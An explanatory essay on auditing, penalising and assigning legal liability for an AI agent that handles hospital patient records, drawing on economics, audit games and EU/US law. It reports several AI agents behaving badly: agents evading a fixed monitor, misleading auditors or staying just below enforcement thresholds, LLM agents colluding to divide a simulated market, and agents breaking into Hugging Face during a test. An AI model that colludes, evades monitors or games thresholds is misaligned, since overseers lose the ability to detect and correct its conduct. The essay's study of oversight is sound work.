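An auditor who understands the policy may still have a reason not to report what it finds. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an auditor that they choose and pay. Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules:

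- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than an honest audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

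Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

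The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions, but the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

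The old system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm for false reports. H should therefore not be reassured just because U has hired a certified auditor.

The experiment cannot show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. The timing suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since reported pollution jumped when those payments began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules support one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements.

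They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries, and the case of H and U is clearly different. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke ten days later, but cannot see on day 41 whether U still had a copy of record 217 on day 31. But a second auditor can reread the same log, which makes formal verdicts easier to check than pollution readings. Gujarat's plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. An honest report about U would have less effect if nobody acted on it.

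### Language models as auditors

A language model can read far more logs than a person, and can apply rules written in ordinary language. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) studies a case that H might well face, in which an organisation adopts a new rule and wants to check old records against it. One model summarised each record of an agent's work without knowing the rule, and another judged compliance from the summary alone. The study compared this method with giving a model the full record, using 900 records from three standard tests of agents.

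The table gives results for four rules that require the auditor to combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. The score is the probability that the auditor rates a record with a violation as more suspicious than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows how many violations the auditor caught when it was allowed to wrongly flag at most 10% of compliant records.

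| Auditor | Score | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 12-billion-parameter model, summary | 0.78 | 60% |
| 31-billion-parameter model, full record | 0.71 | 45% |
| 12-billion-parameter model, full record | 0.71 | 6% |

If the best of these auditors examined 500 records, 20 of which contained a violation, then at the same rates it would find 12 and miss eight, and it could raise 48 false alarms. Four out of five accusations would then be wrong. These auditors are small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

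The wording of a rule can also affect the result. Nagarajan and colleagues made small edits to their rules. Some edits reversed the correct verdict, such as moving a spending limit from one cent above an agent's largest purchase to one cent below it. The model that used summaries judged both versions correctly in 88% of these pairs, but in only 74% of the pairs where the edit should have made no difference. U could reasonably contest a verdict that depended on an irrelevant change of wording.

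Summaries worked worst for rules about what a message said, such as a ban on sending someone's private information to others. They also often did not show whether the agent or the user had taken an action, which led to false accusations. For rules that ban a single action, an ordinary program that listed the agent's tool calls did slightly better than the models on two of the three tests, partly because it had access to details missing from some of the records the models received. The program did no better than chance on one set of rules that combined several facts. H could therefore leave dates and record numbers to a program and use a language model to select cases for a person to read.

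Adding a second AI auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two auditors each miss 40% of violations, both will miss 16% if their mistakes are independent, but 40% if they always miss the same ones. An auditor can also share the agent's mistakes. Suppose U's agent takes "outside U" to mean "outside the country" and sends records to a local company. An auditor built on the same model might interpret the rule the same way and approve the transfer. Nagarajan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. *Beyond Single-Policy* found that estimated error rates vary between families of models used as judges, which is a reason to use more than one family but does not show that their mistakes are independent.

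An agent might also deliberately mislead its auditor. Nagarajan and colleagues told the auditing model to ignore any instructions inside a record, but did not test agents that tried to hide evidence. They cite other research in which agents trained against a fixed monitor learned to evade it.

An auditor can also test an agent directly instead of reading its old records. *PROBE* (2026) trains a small language model to question a larger agent while posing as a customer or a tester. The small model sees only the conversation, and its training rewards it for finding failures it has not already found. Some failures, such as making a change before the user has confirmed it, do not appear in the agent's final answer. H could test U's agent this way before releasing any records, but the test would show what the agent might do, not what it did during the 30 days.

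### Checking the auditor and appealing a verdict

Repeat measurements like Gujarat's could be used to check any auditor, whether a person or a program. If a second auditor re-examined a random 20% of verdicts, an auditor who had falsified five verdicts would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of those five re-examined. The second auditor should have no prospect of taking over the first one's work, because otherwise it might gain by finding fault. For an AI auditor, H and U could add test records whose correct verdicts they already know.

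A permanent body can supervise auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created one for the auditors of public companies in the United States. This body decides who may audit those companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

Random checks will miss some wrong verdicts, so U also needs a way to appeal. Suppose an auditor finds that U's agent read record 301 after the patient withdrew consent. If U believes the auditor's program made an error, anyone with access to the evidence can run the check again. If U believes H's clerk entered the wrong date, someone has to examine the patient's original letter. If H and U disagree about whether opening a backup counts as "reading", repeating the check will not help, and they need a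 person or court with the authority to interpret the rule.

Such an appeal is possible only if the auditor states which rule it applied, which log entries it relied on and, if it used a language model, which model and instructions. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep full records as well as summaries, and to have a person review the full record before any decision with serious consequences. A protected program that outputs only "not permitted" would leave U with nothing specific to contest. H and U could have the program also produce an encrypted explanation that only the appeal body can open.

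The evidence has to be kept until the deadline for appeals, so a short deadline would let U delete the patients' details sooner. Patients should be able to appeal too, because H and U might both be content with a verdict that no leak occurred. But patients can appeal only if they know about the audit, so H would have to tell those whose records were in question.

H must also decide whether U's agent keeps its access during an appeal. Suspending the agent delays U's research if the verdict was wrong, but letting it continue may allow more records to leak if the verdict was right.

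## When later penalties are enough and when an act must be stopped

Once a verdict against U is final, H can impose a penalty. The penalty cannot prevent the violation it punishes, but the prospect of it may have deterred U from committing others. H can rely on deterrence only if U would lose more from a violation than it gains and H can accept the violations that happen anyway.

### When a violation does not pay

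Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking a rule as an economic choice. People break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources in another way. Let g be the gain from a violation, p the probability that an auditor detects it and H enforces the penalty, and F the size of the penalty. The violator's expected return is

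p(g − F) + (1 − p)g = g − pF,

so the violation does not pay when

pF ≥ g.

Suppose a small company operates the agent for U and could save €2,000 by passing 40 records to the labelling company. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must be at least 2,000 / 0.05 = €40,000 to deter this. But if the operator has only €10,000, a €40,000 penalty deters it no more than a €10,000 one. Its expected penalty is 5% of €10,000, or €500, so H would have to raise the chance of detection to 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%.

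In this formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker showed that this holds only for violators who are indifferent to risk. Those who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty, and those who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of detection. Raising the chance of detection costs society more than raising the fine, because detection requires auditors and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If violators were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be very rare inspections with enormous fines. One obstacle is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the fine is so large.

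Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence too. If an auditor penalises a compliant operator with probability e, that operator still pays eF on average, and the condition becomes (p − e)F ≥ g. If e is 1%, the penalty in the example must rise from €40,000 to €50,000.

H could also base the penalty on the harm instead of the gain. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that parties take the right amount of care if they must pay for all the harm they cause. If a party that causes harm h has to pay only with probability q, the payment should be h/q. At a 5% chance of having to pay, a leak that does €8,000 of harm would cost the operator €160,000. This formula suits accidents, but the expected payment is only €8,000, so an operator that stood to gain more than that from a deliberate violation would still commit it. If H wants to deter deliberate transfers whatever the operator's gain,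 the penalty also has to satisfy Becker's condition.

### Operators who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Such parties take too little care and engage too readily in risky activities. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

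Suppose U's operator has €30,000 and a leak would do €100,000 of harm. A filter on outgoing messages costs €2,700 and would cut the chance of a leak from 10% to 2%. The filter is worth buying, since it prevents €8,000 of expected harm. But if the operator must pay for any leak, it can lose only the €30,000 it has. The operator doesn't buy the filter, because it would reduce its expected loss by only 8% of €30,000, or €2,400.

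The result changes if the operator is liable only when it was negligent. Without the filter, it expects to pay 10% of €30,000, or €3,000. With the filter, it has taken due care and pays nothing even if a leak occurs, so it spends the €2,700. Shavell shows more generally that a negligence rule gives parties with few assets a stronger reason to take care, though an operator with very few assets would still skip the filter. The rule also requires a court to know what precautions were reasonable and whether the operator took them, which is difficult when the precaution is a setting in a fast-changing software system.

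Repeated violations make the problem worse. Suppose the operator with €10,000 gains €2,000 from each of 20 transfers, and each has an independent 5% chance of detection. H has a 64% chance of detecting at least one, but the operator can lose no more than its €10,000, so its expected loss is at most €6,400 against a gain of €40,000. Once the operator is likely to lose everything, further transfers add almost nothing to its expected loss.

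### Four reasons to act earlier

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether society should control a risk through later liability or through safety rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer. The same factors can help H choose between later penalties and prior enforcement.

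The party that understands a risk best should usually choose the precautions. U knows its own systems better than H does, which is a reason to let U decide and hold it liable for any harm. But if U's agent runs on a language model from an outside supplier, U may not know why or when it fails. H also knows better than U which records would do the most damage if the wrong people obtained them.

A lawsuit requires someone to notice the harm and trace it to its source. Shavell considers liability most useful where victims naturally see how harm comes about. A patient would notice money missing from her bank account, but might never learn that a company had a copy of her record. If 20 hospitals had shared similar data with different agents, even a patient who recognised her own record might not be able to tell which agent had leaked it.

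Liability usually costs less to administer than safety rules, because its costs arise only after harm has occurred, whereas somebody has to apply safety rules all the time. Automating the checks can reverse this. If an automatic check costs €0.001 and a typical investigation and claim costs €5,000, checking every action is cheaper whenever more than one action in five million would lead to a claim. If a person has to approve each action at a cost of €2, the threshold rises to one in 2,500. These thresholds don't account for the harm itself or the cost of mistaken refusals.

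An operator's ability to pay matters most when many copies of an agent share a fault. Suppose a supplier with €1 million provides the same agent to 100 universities and must pay for the agent's leaks. Each copy has a 1% chance per month of a leak that causes €100,000 of harm.

| | Each copy fails independently | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Usually between zero and three leaks a month | No leaks in 99% of months, 100 leaks in the rest |
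| Expected harm per month | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Supplier's expected payment per month | about €100,000 | €10,000 |

The expected harm is the same in both columns. But when all the copies fail together, the harm is €10 million and the supplier can pay only a tenth of it. This cuts the supplier's financial incentive to prevent the fault by 90%, even though it could pay for any single leak in full.

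Later penalties are also less useful when an agent acts quickly. An agent that sends one record a second needs less than nine minutes to send all 500. A weekly inspection might stop a slow leak halfway, but it would find this one only after it was complete. H would then have a strong case for compensation, but it would be too late to protect any of the records.

### Choosing what to inspect

H could raise the chance of detection by inspecting more, but its budget is limited. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies how an auditor should divide its attention, using the example of a hospital that audits its employees' use of patient records.

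The auditor can inspect only one of n possible targets. It announces how likely it is to inspect each target and how large a fine x it will impose. The violator then chooses the most profitable target. If pᵢ is the probability of inspecting target i, the violator's expected return from that target is

pᵢ(Aᵢ − x) + (1 − pᵢ)Bᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the violator's payoff before the fine if the auditor inspects the target, and Bᵢ is the payoff if it does not. The auditor's expected result is

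pᵢCᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)Dᵢ − ax,

where Cᵢ and Dᵢ are the auditor's results with and without an inspection, and a is the cost to the auditor of each euro of fine. This last term is there because high fines have side effects. Blocki and colleagues mention that a fearful working environment can make a hospital less productive.

The auditor announces its plan because a good plan should work even when the violator knows it. It keeps secret only which target it will audit on a given day.

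Suppose H can afford one inspection and fears two violations. U's operator could gain €8,000 by sending records to a third party, or €2,000 by reading old copies after day 30. If H catches the operator, it loses the gain and pays the fine. To make both violations unprofitable, H needs

p₁ ≥ 8,000 / (8,000 + x) and p₂ ≥ 2,000 / (2,000 + x).

The probabilities must add up to 1. The smallest fine that satisfies both conditions is €4,000, with H inspecting transfers two thirds of the time and late reads one third. If H divided its inspections equally, instead of inspecting more often where the operator has more to gain, it would need a fine of €8,000.

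H might still prefer to tolerate some violations. If H set no fine and inspected transfers just over 80% of the time, the operator would prefer late reads. If a late read costs H €1,000 when it inspects and €3,000 when it does not, H loses about €2,600 on average. Deterring both violations with a fine costs H €2,000 if each euro of fine costs it 50 cents in lost cooperation from researchers, so the fine is the better choice. If each euro of fine cost H a full euro, deterrence would cost €4,000 and H would do better to accept the late reads.

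These results assume that inspections always find violations. If they find only half, the fine needed to deter both rises from €4,000 to about €13,500. The model also assumes that outsiders such as journalists expose violations the auditor misses, but a second copy on one of U's disks might never be found.

Later work relaxes some of the original restrictions. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several inspectors, each able to check only certain violations, and a different punishment for each target. H could then use a program to check dates and a person to check purposes, and fine a transfer more heavily than a late read. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers one auditor facing many agents with different interests. It notes that in games of this general kind, the best plan to announce is hard to calculate even with two opponents. An auditor watching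 thousands of agents would probably have to settle for an approximate plan.

### Repairing the harm

A fine paid to H does not help the patients. Repair alone does not deter the operator, because if the operator only has to give back the €2,000 when H catches it, and the chance of detection is 5%, the operator still expects to gain €1,900 from the violation.

Even when penalties go to the victims, lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate them. Shavell cites estimates that administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Because accident insurance can compensate victims more cheaply, he concludes that liability is worthwhile largely because it gives people a reason to reduce risks.

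Database designers use compensating transactions, like those in Povey's system, to repair work that stops halfway. A long transaction can delay shorter ones by holding on to parts of the database. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga. Other transactions can run between the steps, and the system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions correct what it has done so far. If T₁ and T₂ have finished and T₃ fails, the system can carry out

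T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁,

where C₁ and C₂ compensate for the first two steps.

*Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* gives the example of a trip with a flight, a rental car and a hotel. If the hotel is full, the system cancels the car and the flight. Cancelling does not necessarily return the database to its earlier state, because another customer may have booked a seat on the flight in the meantime. The system therefore removes only the cancelled booking instead of restoring the old passenger list.

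Suppose U's agent pays the labelling company €600, sends it 40 records and then fails to get usable labels back. A refund compensates for the payment and leaves both parties where they started, apart from fees and lost time. The nearest equivalent for the records is a request to delete them. But the company's staff may have read them, a backup may survive and the company may already have trained a model on the text. H also has no good way to check that the company has deleted everything. Other parties can see the effects of each step in a saga as soon as that step completes, so a disclosure can become irreversible long before the saga ends.

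A bank can reverse a payment only while it can still recover the money, and an untraceable recipient may already have spent it. In that case, somebody else can at least replace the money.

U can reduce the risk by putting irreversible steps last. If its agent first agrees on the price, tests the labelling service with invented records and obtains H's permission, most failures will happen while the agent can still undo everything. This protects the patients from failed transactions, but not from a transfer that goes as the agent planned.

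### Deposits

H could demand a deposit before releasing any records and keep it if U breaks the rules. H would then not have to find the operator or win a lawsuit against it abroad to collect a fine. However, the deposit must be as large as the fine would have been to deter the same violation. With a 5% chance of detection, a deposit of €10,000 deters only violations worth up to €500, and deterring one worth €2,000 takes a deposit of €40,000.

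A deposit need not cost much for an operator with enough money. At 6% annual interest, tying up €40,000 for 30 days costs about €200. But the deposit has to stay in place until the audit and any appeals are over, and it must not also secure other agents. If the same €40,000 secured 100 copies of an agent and they all failed together, it would provide €400 for each.

An operator without the money cannot take part. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that minimum asset requirements may undesirably exclude parties with few assets. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude some people who would gladly pay the $100,000. H could similarly exclude a small research group whose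 agent is safer than a rich university's.

Somebody must also decide when U loses the deposit. Some blockchains automate this kind of decision. On Ethereum, the participants who confirm transactions put up a deposit and lose part of it if they sign two conflicting blocks. The two signatures prove the violation, so nobody has to interpret a rule. Similar schemes could work for agents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to give agents in online markets permanent cryptographic identities and to encode the limits of their tasks in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Such a program could also hold U's deposit.

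A program could decide whether U had signed two contradictory versions of its log, because both signatures would be evidence, but it could not decide whether a project counted as research. If H made that decision and kept the money, H would profit from finding U guilty. An outside party should therefore hold the deposit and release it only after a verdict that U has had a chance to contest. Even then, an honest operator with a 1% chance of wrongly losing €50,000 would lose €500 on average, and may refuse work worth less than that.

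### Whom a penalty reaches

A fine can influence a language model's choices only if someone mentions it in the model's instructions or uses it in training. Otherwise, it works by influencing people, and H has to decide which of them should bear it.

The operator can remove the agent's email tool, require approval for transfers or switch to another model. Only the developer can correct a fault in every copy at once. If H fines only the operator, the penalty affects the developer only when customers complain or leave. Shavell argues that making a further party liable reduces risk to the extent that this party has money at stake and can control the party causing the harm. By this test, a developer that can update the agent remotely is a better target for liability than one that sold a copy it can no longer change.

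Excluding one agent achieves little, because U can start another. If H excludes U itself, every researcher at U has a reason to make sure that colleagues' agents comply. Excluding U is therefore more effective, but it also punishes researchers who had nothing to do with the violation.

A fine on an organisation may also fail to reach the person who made the decision. If a department at U saves €2,000 and the university's central budget pays the fine, the head of department still gains. Prison can deter people who would lose little money from a fine, and Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies for parties who cannot pay. But prison is costly for society and works only where a court can identify a responsible person.

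### Fining agents in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models respond to penalties that affect them directly. The violation was collusion between two firms in a simulated market, each run by an agent. In each round, each agent decided how much of two products to make, and each product's price fell as total output rose. The agents saw the results of up to 30 earlier rounds and kept notes, but could not message each other.

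An earlier study by Lin and colleagues had shown that agents could divide a market between firms without being told to. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply, and the agents soon split the market so that each firm nearly monopolised its cheaper product.

The new experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three of the six pairings, both firms used the same model, and in the other three they used different ones. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three conditions:

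- **No rule.** The agents simply sought profit.
- **Written ban.** Their instructions prohibited collusion and market division, with no penalty.
- **Enforcement.** A program looked for signs of collusion in the published results. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit (at least $200), and finally exclude a firm from the market for several rounds. Firms could earn credits towards a smaller fine by competing again.

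In every round of the enforcement condition, the agents received a notice stating their current status and the possible penalties, and giving advice on how to recover. The program did not change their decisions. The researchers rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with normal competition.

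| Condition | Mean rating | Runs with severe collusion | Mean total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Enforcement | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the mean collusion rating in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect overall, and collusion between two GPT-5 Mini agents was worse under the ban than with no rule. The ban's weak effect fits Lee and Lee's finding that models sometimes broke a duty stated only in their instructions.

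Deterrence was far from complete. Over 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and excluded firms 12 times. It took at least one of these steps in 81 runs. No run received a rating of 0, so every run showed some sign of market division.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base their design on the same condition as Becker's, that the expected loss from penalties must at least equal the extra profit from collusion. In their market, p can be high because the program has access to every price and quantity, whereas H would see only part of what U's agent did. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, because the agents always received both. An agent may have changed course because a notice explained how to recover, rather than because the fine made collusion unprofitable.

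The agents were playing firms whose goal was profit, and the fines reduced their simulated profits. U's agent would instead have a research task, and might ignore a fine that did not interfere with it. The researchers warn that agents could also learn to stay just below the fixed thresholds that trigger a case. They have not tested markets with more than two firms or agents that can talk to each other. The result supports telling agents about real, automatic consequences, but it does not justify removing a block that protects something irreplaceable.

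### Three acts in the hospital example

Every new request to read a permitted record has to reach H's server, so H can check it in advance with little delay. If an automatic check adds 20 milliseconds, 500 reads take ten seconds longer. If a member of staff spent two minutes approving each one, the reads would take almost 17 hours of work. H should use the automatic check and allow an emergency override with later review. An auditor can examine the purpose of the reads afterwards, because the automatic check cannot establish it and U can often correct a misuse that stays within the university, for example by withdrawing an analysis.

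Passing records on does irreversible harm, and a penalty large enough to deter deliberate transfers would not prevent accidental ones. Suppose a leak of 40 records would do €200,000 of harm, and the chance of a leak during the 30 days is 2% with the threat of penalties alone. The expected harm is €4,000. An independently run gateway that blocks outgoing records costs €1,500, reduces the chance to 0.2% and causes €500 of delay through mistaken refusals. Including the remaining €400 of expected harm, the total is €2,400, so the gateway is worth having. A gateway can still miss a leak, so if H considers any leak unacceptable, it should keep the records on its own server and let the agent submit questions.

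H should also keep the penalty. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), using both safety rules and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators do not know enough about the risks to rely on rules, and liability misses parties who escape lawsuits or cannot pay. The gateway stops transfers that the operator could never pay for, and the threat of a penalty discourages the operator from looking for a way around the gateway.

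Missing the deletion deadline is a failure to act, so H cannot block it, and a hidden copy is hard to find. But H can require U to deliver a certificate from an independent inspector by the end of day 31. Everyone can see whether the certificate has arrived, so the chance of detecting a delay is 100%. If keeping the records is worth €50 a day to the operator, a charge of just over €50 a day makes delay unprofitable.

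The penalty for hiding a copy from the inspector must be much larger. If hiding it is worth €2,000 and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty must again be at least €40,000. H could secure both amounts with one deposit. An outside party would deduct the daily charge until the certificate arrived and return the rest once the time for audits and appeals had passed. A late deletion can still prevent future leaks, so a daily charge makes sense here, though it would not for a record already in a stranger's hands.

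## Who pays under current law and contracts

H's contract with U can set a penalty for a leak, but the patients are not parties to it. The patients' compensation depends on the law, as does much of what H can recover from anyone except U.

Suppose that on day 15 U's agent sends 40 records to the labelling company. U bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on a language model from a separate developer. A court awards each of the 40 patients €2,000 for distress, or €80,000 in total. The agent cannot pay, because neither EU nor American law treats software as a person that can own money or defend a lawsuit.

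### The patient's claim against the hospital and the university

In the EU, the patients would rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. H is the controller of its patient records. U probably becomes a controller too when it copies the records for its own research, but it would be H's processor if it only analysed them on H's instructions.

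Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone harmed by an infringement a right to compensation, including for distress. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about Austria's postal service, that claimants must show actual damage but that it need not be serious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be enough for someone who had only lost control of data that strangers collected from Facebook. At that rate the 40 patients would receive €4,000 in total, although a leaked diagnosis could justify more.

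Article 5(2) requires a controller to be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles. In another 2023 case, about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. In a dispute about security, the uncertainty left by an incomplete log therefore counts against U.

A controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. H might manage this if it had examined U's safeguards and released only the permitted records, but might not if it never asked whether the agent had an unrestricted email tool. U would find it harder to escape liability. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that a controller cannot avoid liability simply by showing that a member of staff ignored instructions, and blaming software is unlikely to work better.

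If H and U are both responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the patients for the full amount. A patient can therefore sue H, the organisation she knows, without working out how U's agent operates. H can then reclaim U's share from U.

### From the university to the model developer

The vendor's position depends on where the agent runs. If the vendor hosts it and handles the records for U, the vendor is U's processor. Article 28 requires a contract under which the vendor must process the data only on U's documented instructions, delete or return it when the service ends, and allow U to audit the vendor. If the vendor passes the records to the developer's servers, the developer becomes a further processor. The vendor needs U's authorisation for this and remains fully liable to U if the developer fails to meet its data protection duties.

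Processors are liable to patients only if they break a duty that the GDPR places on processors or depart from the controller's lawful instructions. If U runs the agent and the model on its own servers, neither supplier handles the data, so the patients will usually have no claim against either supplier under Article 82.

Suppose the patients collect the full €80,000 from H, and the court finds H responsible for a quarter of the damage and U for the rest. U blames a faulty filter in the agent. The vendor's contract limits its liability to a year's fees (€12,000), and the developer's terms exclude liability for what customers' agents do.

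| Party | Pays | Recovers | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | €80,000 to the patients | €60,000 from U | €20,000 |
| U | €60,000 to H | €12,000 from the vendor | €48,000 |
| Vendor | €12,000 to U | nothing | €12,000 |
| Developer | nothing | nothing | €0 |

If U could not pay, H might have to bear the whole €80,000. H and U can agree on a different division between themselves, but they cannot reduce what the patients may claim.

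Many organisations may not have settled these questions in advance. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, describes a simulated crisis that her organisation, EqualAI, ran for executives who develop and deploy agents. At the fictional company, vendor contracts did not specify who was responsible for an agent's errors, and the audit trails were too thin to reconstruct what the agent had done. Vogel also cites 59 publicly recorded incidents with agents since July 2025, which took a median of 70 days to come to light. At that median, a leak on day 15 would surface on day 85, nearly eight weeks after H's audit.

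### Product liability from 9 December

Product liability lets a victim claim directly from a manufacturer, regardless of any contracts between businesses. Directive 2024/2853 revises the EU's 1985 rules and makes clear that software is a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that develops an agent or sells one under its own brand counts as the manufacturer (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

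The directive would probably not help the 40 patients. It covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use professionally. A leak does not destroy or corrupt data, and under the directive's preamble a privacy infringement alone does not trigger liability. A patient who developed a recognised psychiatric illness because of the leak might have a claim. H and U could not claim for their own costs, because only natural persons can claim.

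The result would be different if the agent could write to H's database. Suppose a defect made it delete a penicillin allergy from record 217, and a doctor then gave the patient penicillin. The patient could claim compensation for her injury from the vendor, and from the developer if the model was a defective component. A court could order the companies to disclose technical evidence, and could presume a defect if they refused. If the complexity of the case made proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume a defect or a causal link that she had shown to be likely. Januschewsky (2026) adds in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software.

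Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament when Januschewsky reported on 4 December, although the consultation on its draft had ended on 12 November. Until a country passes its law, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

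In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The presumption would have helped a patient who could show that the vendor had skipped a required test but could not show how this led to the leak.

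The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and the European Parliament is divided over reviving it. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in an October debate. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives victims no right to damages, so it leaves compensation to other law.

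The debate also concerned agents that cause harm before their developer releases them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In such a case one company is both operator and developer, so there is no dispute between the two. Product liability covers products that are on the market or in service, so it may not cover a model still under test. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

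### Contracts and negligence in the United States

American law has long allowed software to commit its user to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a court cannot reject a contract solely because software took part, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If an American university's agent ordered labelling for $600 as instructed, the university would owe the money.

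The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. Under the uniform act, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction if that agent offered no chance to correct the mistake. The act has no matching rule for a person whose own agent makes the mistake. That person has to rely on general contract law. The open questions listed in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) include whether agents' actions bind their users and how courts will divide liability for harm.

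The law of agency does not easily fit software agents, because a legal agent is a person who owes duties to the principal and whom others can sue. Courts can instead treat software as a tool and hold its user responsible. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

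HIPAA gives individuals no right to sue, so an American patient would probably claim negligence. She would have to prove that H, U or a supplier failed to take reasonable care and that this harmed her. She might argue that U should have removed the agent's email tool, while U might reply that the vendor had promised a working filter. H's own claim against the vendor could fail because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially where the parties have no contract with each other.

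Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or blame one another. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the law assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and that legislators should require systems for tracing actions between agents. If U's agent gave work to a second company's agent, which gave it to a third, AB 316 would stop each company from blaming its software but would not help a patient find out which agent had leaked her record.

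### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the leading American case on agents acting in other companies' systems, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and buy them.

In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. Amazon had relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that collected users' data from social networks. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that decision established that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with the company.

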